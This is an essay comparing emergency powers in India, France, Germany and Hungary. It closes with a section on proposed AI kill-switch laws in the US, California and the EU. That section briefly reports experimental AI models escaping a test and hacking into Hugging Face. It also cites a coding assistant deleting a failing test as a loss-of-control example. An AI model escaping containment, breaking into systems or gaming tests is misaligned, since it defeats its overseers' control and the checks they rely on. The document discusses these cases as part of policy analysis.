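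| First vote | Within two months, by a simple majority | Within one month, by a majority of all members and two thirds of those voting, in each house | The government could win the vote on its own, weeks after the arrests |
| Renewal | None | Every six months, by the same majority | The government never had to ask again |
| Revocation | By the government | Also by a simple majority of the Lok Sabha; one tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days | Parliament had no power to end the emergency |
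| Rights | The president could suspend the enforcement of any fundamental right | He cannot suspend the enforcement of Articles 20 and 21 | Detainees could not go to court |

The new voting rules would have changed little in 1975, because Gandhi had the votes to meet them and the Lok Sabha confirmed the emergency after 28 days, just inside the new limit. A single party can win two thirds of the seats, as Congress did in 1971, so the rules do not guarantee the "almost total consensus in the country" that Bhushan hoped a future emergency would need.

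Under the cabinet rule, Gandhi would have had to call her ministers together on the evening of 25 June instead of the next morning. They would probably have agreed, but any minister who objected could have done so before the arrests.

The new trigger would have been a bigger obstacle, since nobody had taken up arms in June 1975. But the president may proclaim an emergency before any rebellion occurs if he is satisfied that there is an "imminent danger" of one, and ministers might have cited Narayan's appeal to the soldiers as evidence of that danger. They would have had to defend that claim in court, because the amendment deleted the August 1975 clause that had put proclamations beyond review.

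The protection of Article 21, which covers life and liberty, is probably the most valuable change. The majority in *ADM Jabalpur* relied on the president's power to suspend enforcement of that article, which the president can no longer do.

Other sections reversed acts of the emergency parliament by abolishing Article 329A, which had protected Gandhi's election, and cutting the normal term of the Lok Sabha back to five years. A new article protects newspapers that publish substantially true reports of parliamentary proceedings without malice, which would have prevented some of the censorship of July 1975.

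The amendment left some gaps. The automatic suspension of Article 19, which includes freedom of speech, now applies only in war or external aggression. But in an armed rebellion the president can still use Article 359 to stop people from enforcing that freedom in court. The Lok Sabha can still extend its own term during an emergency. The government also proposed a referendum on any constitutional change that would impair democracy or fundamental rights, but the final Act omits it.

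A large enough majority can also undo the reform. In 1988 Parliament restored "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency, but only in Punjab, where there was an insurgency. No government used the provision, and Parliament repealed it within two years.

### The section no government has brought into force

Section 3 of the amendment dealt with preventive detention, whether or not there was an emergency. Under Article 22, the state may detain a person for three months before an advisory board must find sufficient cause. The government chooses the board, and Parliament can allow longer detention without one. Section 3 would have cut the three months to two, let the chief justice of the High Court choose the members, and ended Parliament's power to bypass the board. Bhushan compared the new board to a judge deciding on bail, whom the public trusts because the government does not pick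 him for the case.

The Act let the government choose when each section took effect. Most sections, including the new Article 352, came into force on 20 June 1979, according to the annotated text in Parliament of India's *Constitution (44th amendment) act 1978* (1978). Section 3 did not, although Gandhi had earlier detained the governing party's leaders. After she returned to power in 1980, her government introduced the National Security Act, a new preventive detention law.

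Detainees asked the Supreme Court to order the government to bring section 3 into force. The court refused in December 1981 by three votes to two. In *A. K. Roy, Etc vs Union Of India And Anr*, Chandrachud (1981) wrote for the majority that Parliament had left the timing to the government's "unfettered judgment", though it could not have intended to give ministers "a kind of veto". He and Bhagwati, who agreed with him, had been in the majority in *ADM Jabalpur*.

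Justice A. C. Gupta dissented, arguing that Parliament had meant the government to act within a reasonable time. The India Forum's *Improving Preventive Detention Laws* (2023) supports his view and reports that section 3 was still not in force 44 years after the president signed the amendment. In early 2026, NDTV's *Centre Opposes Sonam Wangchuk's Release* (2026) still described the three-month rule as the law.

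### Detention without an emergency

The National Security Act allows the authorities to detain a person for up to 12 months to protect national security, public order or essential supplies. Other detention laws, some made by the states, cover gambling, bootlegging and video piracy. The India Forum cites official figures showing more than 12,000 people in preventive detention in 2021, when no emergency was in force. That is about a third of the number held under MISA in the 21 months of Gandhi's emergency. The comparison is rough, because the later figure covers many laws and India's population had more than doubled.

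Officials can also use these laws against political opponents. In 2019, after the government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, the authorities there detained three former chief ministers for months under the state's Public Safety Act. Hindustan Times' *Preventive detention ‘draconian’ measure, needs safeguards* reports that many of the detained politicians went to court but judges intervened little. The government thus detained opponents in one region, as Gandhi's had nationwide, but without invoking Article 352.

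In other cases the courts have freed people. Police in Uttar Pradesh accused Mulla Afroz of organising a riot in which four people died. The Indian Express' *Can a police confession justify NSA detention* (2026) reports that the local magistrate ordered his detention under the National Security Act more than a month after a court had granted him bail in one of the six cases against him. He eventually obtained bail in all six but remained in jail. The detention relied partly on a confession to the police, which Afroz said they had extracted by torture. On 29 September 2026 the Supreme Court quashed the detention and ordered the state to pay a million rupees in costs.

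Judicial review worked in that case, but it took most of a year. In the case of the climate activist Sonam Wangchuk, detained in September 2025, the Supreme Court had been considering his wife's habeas corpus petition for more than 150 days when *Wangchuk, preventive detention and the reach of State power*, in The New Indian Express, criticised the delay. Wangchuk had the right to go to court, which detainees lacked in 1976, but it did him little good during those months.

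India's main anti-terrorism law, the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, requires a criminal charge and a trial, but it makes bail so difficult that a suspect can spend years in prison before a verdict. According to Business Standard's *UAPA cases in 2024 were fewest in a decade, but convictions surged*, the police made 19,868 arrests under the Act between 2014 and 2024, and 93 per cent of cases were pending in the courts in 2024. Pankaj and Sasikumar (2026) report in *Datanomics* that the share of cases pending for more than three years rose from 24 per cent in 2017 to 51 per cent in 2023. The conviction rate rose from 4 per cent in 2023 to 37 per cent in 2024, but one year's figures are not enough to show that prosecutions have improved.

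### France: an opinion after 60 days

France's 2008 reform addressed the length of an emergency under Article 16. Once the president has held the powers for 30 days, the president of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the original conditions still apply. After 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it may do so again at any time afterwards.

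The Council's finding does not bind the president. The English translation in Constitute's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)* calls it a "decision", but the French text calls it an *avis public*, a public opinion. No provision requires the president to give up his powers if the opinion is unfavourable. Parliament could use it as evidence in proceedings to remove him for a serious breach of duty, but removal would need a two-thirds vote.

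Had the automatic review existed in 1961, it would have fallen on 22 June. Parliament was then in session and the government was working, so the Council would have found it hard to claim that the work of the public authorities was still interrupted. It might still have done so, because it had read that condition loosely in April. De Gaulle might also have ignored an unfavourable opinion, as he did in 1962 when the Council privately advised against his referendum.

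The reform would therefore have put pressure on de Gaulle three months before he stopped using his emergency powers, which is an improvement on the original clause. But the reform does not settle whether deputies may pass laws or censure the government outside normal sessions, which Chaban-Delmas ruled they could not.

### The state of emergency of 2015–17

French governments have instead used the state of emergency under the 1955 statute, for example during the riots of 2005. On the evening of 13 November 2015, while gunmen were still killing people in Paris, President François Hollande announced on television that his ministers, who had not yet met, would declare a state of emergency. The attacks killed 130 people.

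Under the statute, the authorities can search homes without a judge's permission, confine people to a particular place, ban demonstrations and close meeting places. In November 2015 the National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend the state of emergency beyond its first 12 days. *The French Case or the Hidden Dangers* (Guérin-Bargues, 2018) lists five laws that each extended it by two to seven months, the last until July 2017. A sixth extended it to 1 November 2017, by which time it had been in force for 718 days, more than four times as long as de Gaulle's use of Article 16.

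The authorities used the powers most heavily at the start. By 12 January 2016 they had carried out 3,021 searches, almost a third of them in the first week, and ordered 381 house arrests. A parliamentary committee had by then concluded that the emergency had already had most of its effect. Of the more than 4,000 searches carried out by December 2016, almost 670 led to criminal proceedings, but only 20 of those proceedings involved the anti-terrorism prosecutors in Paris. The searches may also have disrupted plans or produced intelligence, but it is hard to see what they achieved in the second year.

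Before the UN climate conference in Paris that December, the government also used the powers to put 27 environmental campaigners under house arrest, though they had nothing to do with the attacks. This was abuse, even though the statute allowed it. One campaigner took his case to the Constitutional Council, which upheld the law without asking whether the reason for a house arrest had to match the reason for the emergency.

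Parliament voted six times to extend the emergency and did little to restrain the government. In November 2015 members raised the maximum daily period of confinement at home from the government's proposed eight hours to twelve. On 14 July 2016, as ministers were preparing to let the emergency end, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice. Ministers asked for another three months, and parliament gave them six. No one referred any of the first five extension laws to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and the prime minister had warned senators in 2015 that a referral was "always risky".

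Guérin-Bargues reports that people challenged about 18 per cent of some 400 house arrests in court, and that judges suspended 11. The courts helped even less with searches, which are over before anyone can object. The first 3,594 searches led to only 22 claims for compensation. The Council did strike down the power to copy computer data during a search without a judge's approval. Parliament responded by letting the police copy the data without approval but requiring approval to use it, and the Council accepted this.

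In October 2017 the French parliament passed an ordinary anti-terrorism law to replace the state of emergency. It made four of the emergency powers available at any time, under stricter conditions: creating security zones, closing places of worship, restricting a suspect's movements and searching homes. The authorities may use these powers only to prevent terrorism, they must leave a suspect free to move within at least his own municipality, and a judge must approve each search in advance. Parliament had set the four powers to lapse at the end of 2020, but it postponed the date and then made them permanent in 2021.

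### Germany in 1977 and 2020

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the West German employers' federation, and demanded the release of its imprisoned members. The authorities cut these prisoners off from each other and the outside world, including their lawyers. At first no statute allowed this, so ministers relied on the criminal-law rule of necessity, which can justify breaking a law to avert a greater danger.

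The government imposed the contact ban first, and at the end of the month the Bundestag took a few days to pass a law authorising it. The law also introduced two safeguards: a ban lapses after 30 days unless the authorities renew it, and a court must confirm it within two weeks. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1978.

On 25 March 2020, during the pandemic, the Bundestag declared an "epidemic situation of national significance" under the Infection Protection Act, which allowed the health minister to depart from some statutes by decree. The Länder governments imposed most of the restrictions on daily life. The declaration needed only an ordinary majority, and at first it had no end date. From March 2021 it lapsed after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it, and the Bundestag let it expire on 25 November 2021.

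The courts reviewed the restrictions throughout. In October 2020, for example, judges in Baden-Württemberg and Lower Saxony suspended bans on hotels accepting guests from areas with many infections. In April 2021 the Bundestag imposed night curfews and other restrictions by federal law wherever infections passed a set level. The Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions in November, after they had expired.

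### Böckenförde's case for an explicit clause

In 1978 Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional lawyer who later sat on the Constitutional Court, argued for a broader emergency clause. Pasquino quotes his argument at length in *Constitutionalizing Emergency Power in a Time of Jihadist Terrorism*. Böckenförde predicted that a state in serious danger will act whether or not its constitution provides for the danger. If the constitution contains no suitable powers, officials will ignore limits that seem wrong for the situation and justify this by an unwritten authority that has no limits. An explicit clause, in his view, can define the powers and confine them to the crisis.

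Böckenförde thought it worse to pass illiberal laws in supposedly normal times than to take special powers in a declared emergency that has to end. In 1981 he added that the body that declares an emergency should not also use the powers.

The contact ban is good evidence for his prediction, since ministers imposed it without a statute. It also casts doubt on Lenz's 1968 promise that written emergency rules would make such improvisation unnecessary. The Basic Law's clauses covered war and armed revolt but gave no special powers against a small group of terrorists, and parliament has never added any.

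One objection to emergency clauses is that they invite use. After an attack, a president who can declare an emergency looks weak if he does not, and once he has, nobody wants to be responsible for ending it before the next attack. The French state of emergency fits this account well, though it was based on a statute rather than a constitutional clause. The political theorist Bernard Manin has argued that emergency powers are meant for short crises, while terrorism may continue indefinitely.

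In 2016, Hollande tried to write the state of emergency into the French constitution. He argued that the existing clauses did not fit the attacks, because the public authorities were still working and there was no war or armed uprising, which a state of siege requires. Opponents replied that the 1955 statute already gave the government what it needed. Pasquino argues that they missed the point of a constitutional clause, which is to restrain the majority that would otherwise control the statute.

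The draft did little of this. Ministers would still have declared the emergency, and an ordinary majority could have renewed it any number of times. But the draft capped each extension at three months, which would have ruled out the six- and seven-month extensions parliament later passed.

The two houses adopted different versions, largely because of a separate article that would have stripped convicted terrorists of French nationality, and Hollande gave up in March. Pasquino suspects that Hollande also feared splitting his party before the presidential election. Pasquino would have required the consent of the opposition or the Constitutional Council for each renewal. Requiring the opposition's consent would not have helped much in July 2016, when the conservative opposition demanded more powers than the government had asked for.

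### Did strict clauses push governments towards statutes?

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the theory that tighter emergency clauses pushed governments toward ordinary law. India has had preventive detention laws for most of the time since 1950, and Gandhi's government used one, MISA, for its mass arrests even though it had a very loose emergency clause. Parliament repealed MISA in 1978 and would probably have passed its replacement, the National Security Act, whatever Article 352 said. France's state of emergency statute is also older than Article 16.

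Strict conditions for using emergency clauses may still have had some effect. Hollande could not plausibly have invoked Article 16 in 2015, and the Basic Law gave the German government no special powers to make law in a pandemic. Looser clauses would have given both governments another option, though they might have relied on a statute anyway, as de Gaulle did at first in April 1961.

The statutes also had more safeguards than the old clauses, at least on paper:

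| | Parliament's role | Lapse date | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 in 1961 | None | None | Could not review the invocation or the gravest measures |
| Article 352 in 1975 | One vote | None after that vote | Closed to detainees from April 1976 |
| French state of emergency, 2015–17 | A vote for each extension | Two to seven months for most extensions | Reviewed individual measures, usually afterwards |
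| India's National Security Act | None once the law was in force | Up to 12 months for each detention | Open to detainees, but often slow |
| German contact ban | None once the law was in force | 30 days, renewable | Must confirm each ban |
| German epidemic declaration, 2020–21 | A vote to declare it | Three months from March 2021 | Reviewed restrictions, sometimes suspending them |

The French and German statutes also left in place much of what Gandhi had suspended. Newspapers could criticise the government, opposition leaders stayed out of jail, and France elected a new president and a new National Assembly during its state of emergency. India's detention laws have the weakest safeguards of the group, but a detainee can now challenge an unlawful order, which the Supreme Court refused to allow in 1976.

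Ordinary laws are harder to end than a declared emergency. Gandhi's government revoked the 1975 emergency in a day, which removed the legal basis for censorship and for suspending rights. Ending India's National Security Act, which has been in force for 46 years, or the French powers of 2017 would require parliament to repeal the law. A government that persuaded parliament to do so would be blamed for any attack that followed.

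## Do the three cases hold beyond these countries?

In France, India and Germany, the wording of the emergency clause seems to have mattered less than who controlled parliament and what ordinary law already allowed. Three countries are weak evidence for a general rule. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency at the same time.

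The French and Indian emergencies are in this comparison because they are well known, and emergencies usually become well known because they alarm people. India's 1962 emergency lasted three times as long as Gandhi's, yet it led to no inquiry like the Shah Commission. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* has a stronger form of this selection problem. It reports a clear link between emergencies and the dismantling of democracy in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Democracy had declined in all five, so the comparison leaves out countries that declared an emergency and then returned to normal.

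Germany has not been attacked since it adopted its emergency clauses in 1968, so the three cases include only two emergencies, in France and India. The constitutional text, the leader, the threat and the parliamentary majority all differed between them, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

India's own history allows a slightly better comparison, because the text of Article 352 was essentially the same in 1962, 1971 and 1975. The government jailed the leaders of most opposition parties and censored the whole press only during the emergency declared in 1975, so the wording cannot explain the difference. But the leader and the threat also varied across these emergencies, as they do across the three countries. Cross-national studies can compare hundreds of emergencies and account for some of these differences, but they must reduce each emergency to a few numbers.

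### Scoring a constitution

Bjørnskov and Voigt's Index of Emergency Powers scores a constitution on six questions. Each answer gets a value from 0 to 1, and a higher value favours the executive.

- Three questions measure how easy it is to start an emergency: who may declare it, who must consent, and which grounds justify it.
- The other three measure what the executive gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, whether it may suspend rights, and whether it may seize property or censor the media.

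The overall score is the average of the six scores. Suppose a president may declare an emergency alone (1), without anyone's consent (1), on moderately broad grounds (0.5). He may not dissolve parliament (0), but he may suspend most rights (1) and has some power over property and the press (0.5). The clause scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. It averages 0.83 for ease of declaration and 0.5 for powers gained, and the authors usually analyse these two parts separately.

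The two economists also looked for common types of emergency clause. They compared 351 past and present constitutions on 31 variables and sorted them into six clusters, according to Horváth's summary in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (2025). This grouping is evidence against the common complaint that every emergency constitution is unique.

On paper, the French, Indian and German clauses cover much of the range of emergency provisions. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency* covers 522 constitutions that mention emergencies. About 27 per cent require approval by the first chamber and 15 per cent by both chambers, as India's does. Nearly half, like France's, require no approval or do not specify any. Horváth places Germany's Basic Law among the six most detailed of the 40 European constitutions he compared.

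The scores leave out who has the majority in parliament. A requirement of parliamentary consent gets the same value whether the government is sure to win the vote or sure to lose it, although that was the main difference between India in 1975 and South Korea in 2024. The scores also leave out statutes, because Bjørnskov and Voigt think a government can change these too easily in a crisis to be bound by them. The French state of emergency of 2015–17, which was declared under a statute, would therefore not affect France's score. A country can have a strict clause and a low score but very permissive ordinary law.

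### Wider powers and more deaths

A government can provoke a riot but not an earthquake, so studying natural disasters avoids one problem of cause and effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of disasters, later a chapter of their book, covers 1990 to 2011. It includes each year in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of a country's people, for up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. They tested whether the emergency clause helped to predict the number of deaths, after allowing for the number of people affected, income, population, region and type of government.

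The study found that more people died in countries that grant the executive more emergency powers, the opposite of what drafters intend. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, though more people died in earthquakes and floods where it was easy.

In serious disasters, governments with wider emergency powers also committed more violations of physical integrity rights, which include freedom from torture and political imprisonment. The article is inconsistent about the cause. Its introduction attributes the violations to how easily an emergency can be declared, but its detailed results link them to the extent of the powers.

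The authors conclude that governments use disasters as pretexts. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, soon used a hurricane to impose martial law and emergency taxes, and then ruled for decades. In their data, governments with wider powers also increased spending and regulation more after a disaster, which may have hindered private relief.

Another of their results weakens this argument, as it made no detectable difference whether the government had actually declared an emergency. A power to censor newspapers can hardly cause deaths in a flood if nobody has invoked it. The authors take the result to mean that the clause influences governments even when they do not invoke it. It seems more likely that wide clauses are a sign of something else, such as a government that distrusts its citizens or organises relief badly.

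The kind of state could then determine the kind of clause. The study found that countries with more disasters do not write wider clauses, which rules out one version of this explanation but not the others. Its controls for income and type of government capture only part of a state's competence. The index also does not record which powers a government used after a particular flood, so the study cannot show that any single government used a disaster as a pretext.

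### Do strict clauses protect rights?

Two older studies disagree about the effect of emergency clauses. Davenport (1996) found that governments whose constitutions contained such a clause were less willing to use repression, even under pressure at home. Keith and Poe (2004) studied how domestic unrest affects physical integrity rights and found more abuses where the clause limited the executive more tightly.

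Countries often write tight limits because their governments have abused people before, so Keith and Poe's result does not show that drafters should loosen them. India tightened Article 352 after Gandhi's emergency, and West Germany wrote its long rules with Weimar in mind. If the police and army keep their old habits, a strict clause will appear in the data next to a bad record that it did not cause. Davenport's more encouraging result has the same problem, because a government that already accepts legal limits may be more likely to write an emergency clause.

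Neither result shows whether the limits worked. Judging that would require knowing whether a court or parliament tried to enforce them. In India, for example, the clause limited the government only as far as the Supreme Court was willing to enforce it in 1976.

### What counts as an unlawful emergency?

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, came closer to this question by comparing what governments did with what their constitutions allowed. Of 853 declarations, they classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules when declaring the emergency or while it was in force, or kept it going beyond the constitutional time limit.

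Governments were more likely to act unlawfully after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies were more likely to do so than democracies. Among the 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common during recessions and under constitutions that list more grounds for declaring an emergency.

This definition measures whether a government obeyed the text, not whether it abused its powers. Neither de Gaulle nor Gandhi clearly broke the text of the clause, so both emergencies might well count as lawful, although Gandhi's was a grave abuse. A government that kept a flood emergency in force a few days too long would count as acting unlawfully.

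The pandemic produced a different pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law and more permissive clauses both raised the risk. One possible reason is that democracies actually broke their own rules more often in 2020, when many restricted daily life unusually quickly.

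Another explanation is that breaches are easier to find in democracies. In July 2021, for example, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the government had used the wrong emergency procedure for its first lockdown. Researchers have less evidence where courts rarely rule against the government and newspapers do not report breaches. A stronger rule of law could therefore raise the number of recorded breaches without raising the number of actual ones.

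### Why would a second vote go with more breaches?

Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber also had to approve them, which is the most awkward result for supporters of parliamentary confirmation. They describe it both as an effect of this requirement and as a difference between countries with one chamber and countries with two. These are different claims, because many second chambers have no say over emergencies.

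Part of the explanation may be that constitutions with more rules give governments more rules to break. Suppose that governments skip one required vote in ten, whatever the constitution. If it requires one vote, 10 per cent of emergencies will be unlawful. If it requires two, 19 per cent will be, because there are two chances to skip one. If it requires none, no emergency can be unlawful for this reason, although the executive is under less control.

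A second vote may also discourage some governments from declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in earlier work that governments declare more emergencies where doing so is easy. If 10 of 100 declarations were unlawful, and a second vote deterred half of the 90 lawful ones but none of the unlawful ones, the unlawful share would rise from 10 to 18 per cent (10 of 55) without any increase in unlawful emergencies. The data also omit emergencies that never happened, which is where an effective safeguard would have its greatest effect.

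The causation could also run the other way. Countries where presidents have misused emergency powers have a reason to add another vote, and some will go on electing such presidents. Countries with two chambers also tend to be larger, and many are federal, so their emergencies may involve conflicts between central and regional governments that do not arise in smaller countries.

Requiring approval from both chambers may still lead to breaches. A president who controls only one chamber may ignore the constitution because he expects to lose the second vote. The rule would not have stopped him, but it would have made him break the law openly, which gives courts and soldiers a clearer reason to refuse him. A slow second chamber might also tempt a well-meaning government to act before the vote during a real crisis, which would be a disadvantage of the requirement.

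The data cannot separate these explanations. The result for two-chamber systems comes from the 97 domestic emergencies, only some of which were unlawful, so classifying a few of them differently could change it. The summary of the book version, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), repeats the findings on political turmoil and autocracy but omits this one, perhaps only to save space.

The finding is therefore weak evidence against confirmation. It gives some reason to doubt that adding more votes makes a government more obedient, which fits India in 1975, where both houses had to approve and both did. Judging confirmation itself would require comparing what governments did after votes they might have lost with what they did after votes they could not lose, but the researchers coded only what the constitution required.

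### Emergencies and democratic decline

Other researchers have studied what happens to democracy as a whole. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The risk is small in most years. If 2 in 100 democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

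The data on democracy came from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries. The two researchers had described an earlier version of their work in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). The experts' ratings showed 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The researchers compared years with and without an emergency, allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. Their estimate then was 59 per cent, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how one analyses the data.

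The earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), gives the best reason for caution, which is that an emergency may be a symptom of an ill democracy and may also make the illness worse. A leader who already wants to escape control has a reason to declare one, as Gandhi did after the Allahabad judgment. The crisis itself could also damage democracy. Turkey is the paper's main example. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000. But he had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before the coup, and he might have used the coup to purge his opponents even without a formal emergency.

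Part of the link may also exist by definition, because emergency powers usually restrict the freedoms that the experts are rating. A country whose government bans demonstrations for six months will probably score lower in that year even if it lifts the ban on time. Whether the score recovers matters more. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that a return to normal takes longer where the executive can gain more power from an emergency. This supports limiting the powers, although the worst crises may also be the slowest to end.

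In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democracy declined after emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events but not after those declared over natural disasters. If emergency powers were harmful by themselves, one would expect some damage after floods as well. But governments may use fewer powers after a flood than after a riot, so the comparison does not rule out harm from the powers themselves. Peltz's result also seems to conflict with the finding that rights suffer in disasters, probably because the disaster study included dictatorships and weak democracies.

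Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government. Of the statistical findings, this comes closest to the explanation that best fits India and South Korea, which is that an emergency vote restrains a government only if somebody outside its control can use it. As is usual in such studies, the correlation may not be causal, because a country whose politicians respect judges will have both independent courts and fewer abuses.

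All of these studies also treat an emergency as something that a whole country either has or does not have. *EmPower Data* (Stewart, 2024) partly remedies this by recording emergencies and martial law from 1995 to 2022 and noting, where possible, which places the declarations covered. Researchers could use it to distinguish a curfew in one province from a nationwide one.

### Hungary's emergency since 2020

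In Hungary, the constitution required repeated votes on emergency powers, but the government could win all of them. The prime minister, Viktor Orbán, declared a "state of danger" over the pandemic on 11 March 2020. His emergency decrees would lapse after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend them, and his party and its ally held two thirds of the seats.

On 23 March the opposition blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill on the decrees, which required a four-fifths majority, and so delayed the bill by a week. On 30 March parliament passed it by 137 votes to 53, approving in advance every extension of the decrees for as long as the state of danger lasted. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* described the result as indefinite "rule by decree". Parliament could still withdraw its consent, but the 15-day limit no longer had any effect.

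The same law introduced prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted information that hindered the response to the pandemic. Other measures had an obvious political use. One decree halved the state funding of political parties, and another let the government take a valuable source of local tax from Göd, a town with an opposition mayor and a large Samsung factory.

Hungary's government gave up the state of danger in June 2020, earlier than many of its critics had predicted. At the same time, parliament passed a law that let ministers declare a "medical crisis" and rule by decree on many of the same subjects, for six months at a time and without a vote. France had also moved emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, but with stronger safeguards. In November 2020 the Hungarian government declared a state of danger again, and parliament kept extending it until the end of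 May 2022.

By then the pandemic could no longer justify it. Orbán's coalition had won another two-thirds majority in April, and on 24 May it amended the constitution so that a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country would also be grounds for a state of danger. The government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine, effective the next day. Its decrees soon included special taxes on banks, energy companies and airlines. The war did affect Hungary's economy, but parliament was sitting and could have passed the taxes as laws.

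Hungary's parliament renewed the country's emergency at every deadline through 2025, although the rules look strict. Under revisions that came into force in November 2022, the government may declare a state of danger for only 30 days, and parliament can then extend it by a two-thirds vote for up to 180 days at a time. India's 1978 reform relies on much the same combination of time limits and two-thirds votes. Horváth places Hungary's emergency rules, like Germany's, among the six most detailed in Europe.

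A study that attributed Hungary's later democratic decline to its emergency would overstate the emergency's effect, because the decline began years before the pandemic. Orbán's coalition had already rewritten the constitution in 2011, changed the election rules and gained influence over much of the press, all without emergency powers. It could have passed almost any law through parliament, so decrees mainly let it act faster and with less debate.

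In late 2025 parliament extended the emergency into May 2026, about a month after a general election. The lapse date had meant little while the same majority held parliament. It would matter if that majority changed, because the emergency would then end unless two thirds of the new parliament voted to keep it.

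## What does the record tell designers of emergency powers over AI?

Legislators have begun to draft emergency powers that would let officials order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system in a crisis. Most of these powers would come from ordinary statutes, like France's state of emergency, but they raise the same questions about triggers, votes, courts and end dates as constitutional emergency clauses do.

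Members of the US Congress introduced two such bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would regulate the most powerful models more broadly, and one section would let the government suspend them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records no action after the bill went to committee. Lieu's bill was also still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though he wants it passed before this Congress ends in January.

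California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch". In September 2026 he asked state agencies to propose one, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The agencies' report of 16 November recommends letting officials halt a dangerous model immediately. The recommendations are not binding, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power today. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

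The European Union already has a related power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

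Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give binding directions to essential services, including large data centres, when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A proposed amendment would add powers for AI emergencies. The bill's original power applies more to the data centres that run models than to the companies that build them, so it is hard to compare with the other four.

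| | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred, such as a loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | The Commission considers a restriction "necessary and appropriate" |
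| Who decides | The homeland security secretary | The commerce secretary | State officials | The Commission |
| Who confirms | Nobody; Congress receives a report | Nobody; Congress receives the order within 3 days | The order takes effect at once, pending court review | Nobody |
| Which court, and when | A federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | A federal district court, normally only after a final order | Developers could seek a temporary injunction | EU courts, after the measure |
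| Lapse date | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew | Officials would rescind the order once the imminent danger passed | None |
| What outlives the order | The duty to preserve the model and its records | Separate audit and reporting duties | An official investigation and revised safety guidance | Any commitments the Commission has made binding |

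### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut it down. The homeland security secretary would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year, and so would have a say in which companies are subject to the secretary's own orders.

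A "covered incident" triggers the bill's emergency powers. Some kinds of incident are easy to recognise, such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people. A "loss-of-control scenario" is much vaguer, because it includes any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm required. If someone asks a coding assistant to fix a program and it deletes the failing test instead, it has arguably met this definition. India's term "internal disturbance" had the same fault in 1975. It was broad enough to cover ordinary trouble as well as disasters, and the executive chose when to apply it.

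In another respect the trigger is too narrow. The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so an imminent danger is not enough unless the system has already done something on the list. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

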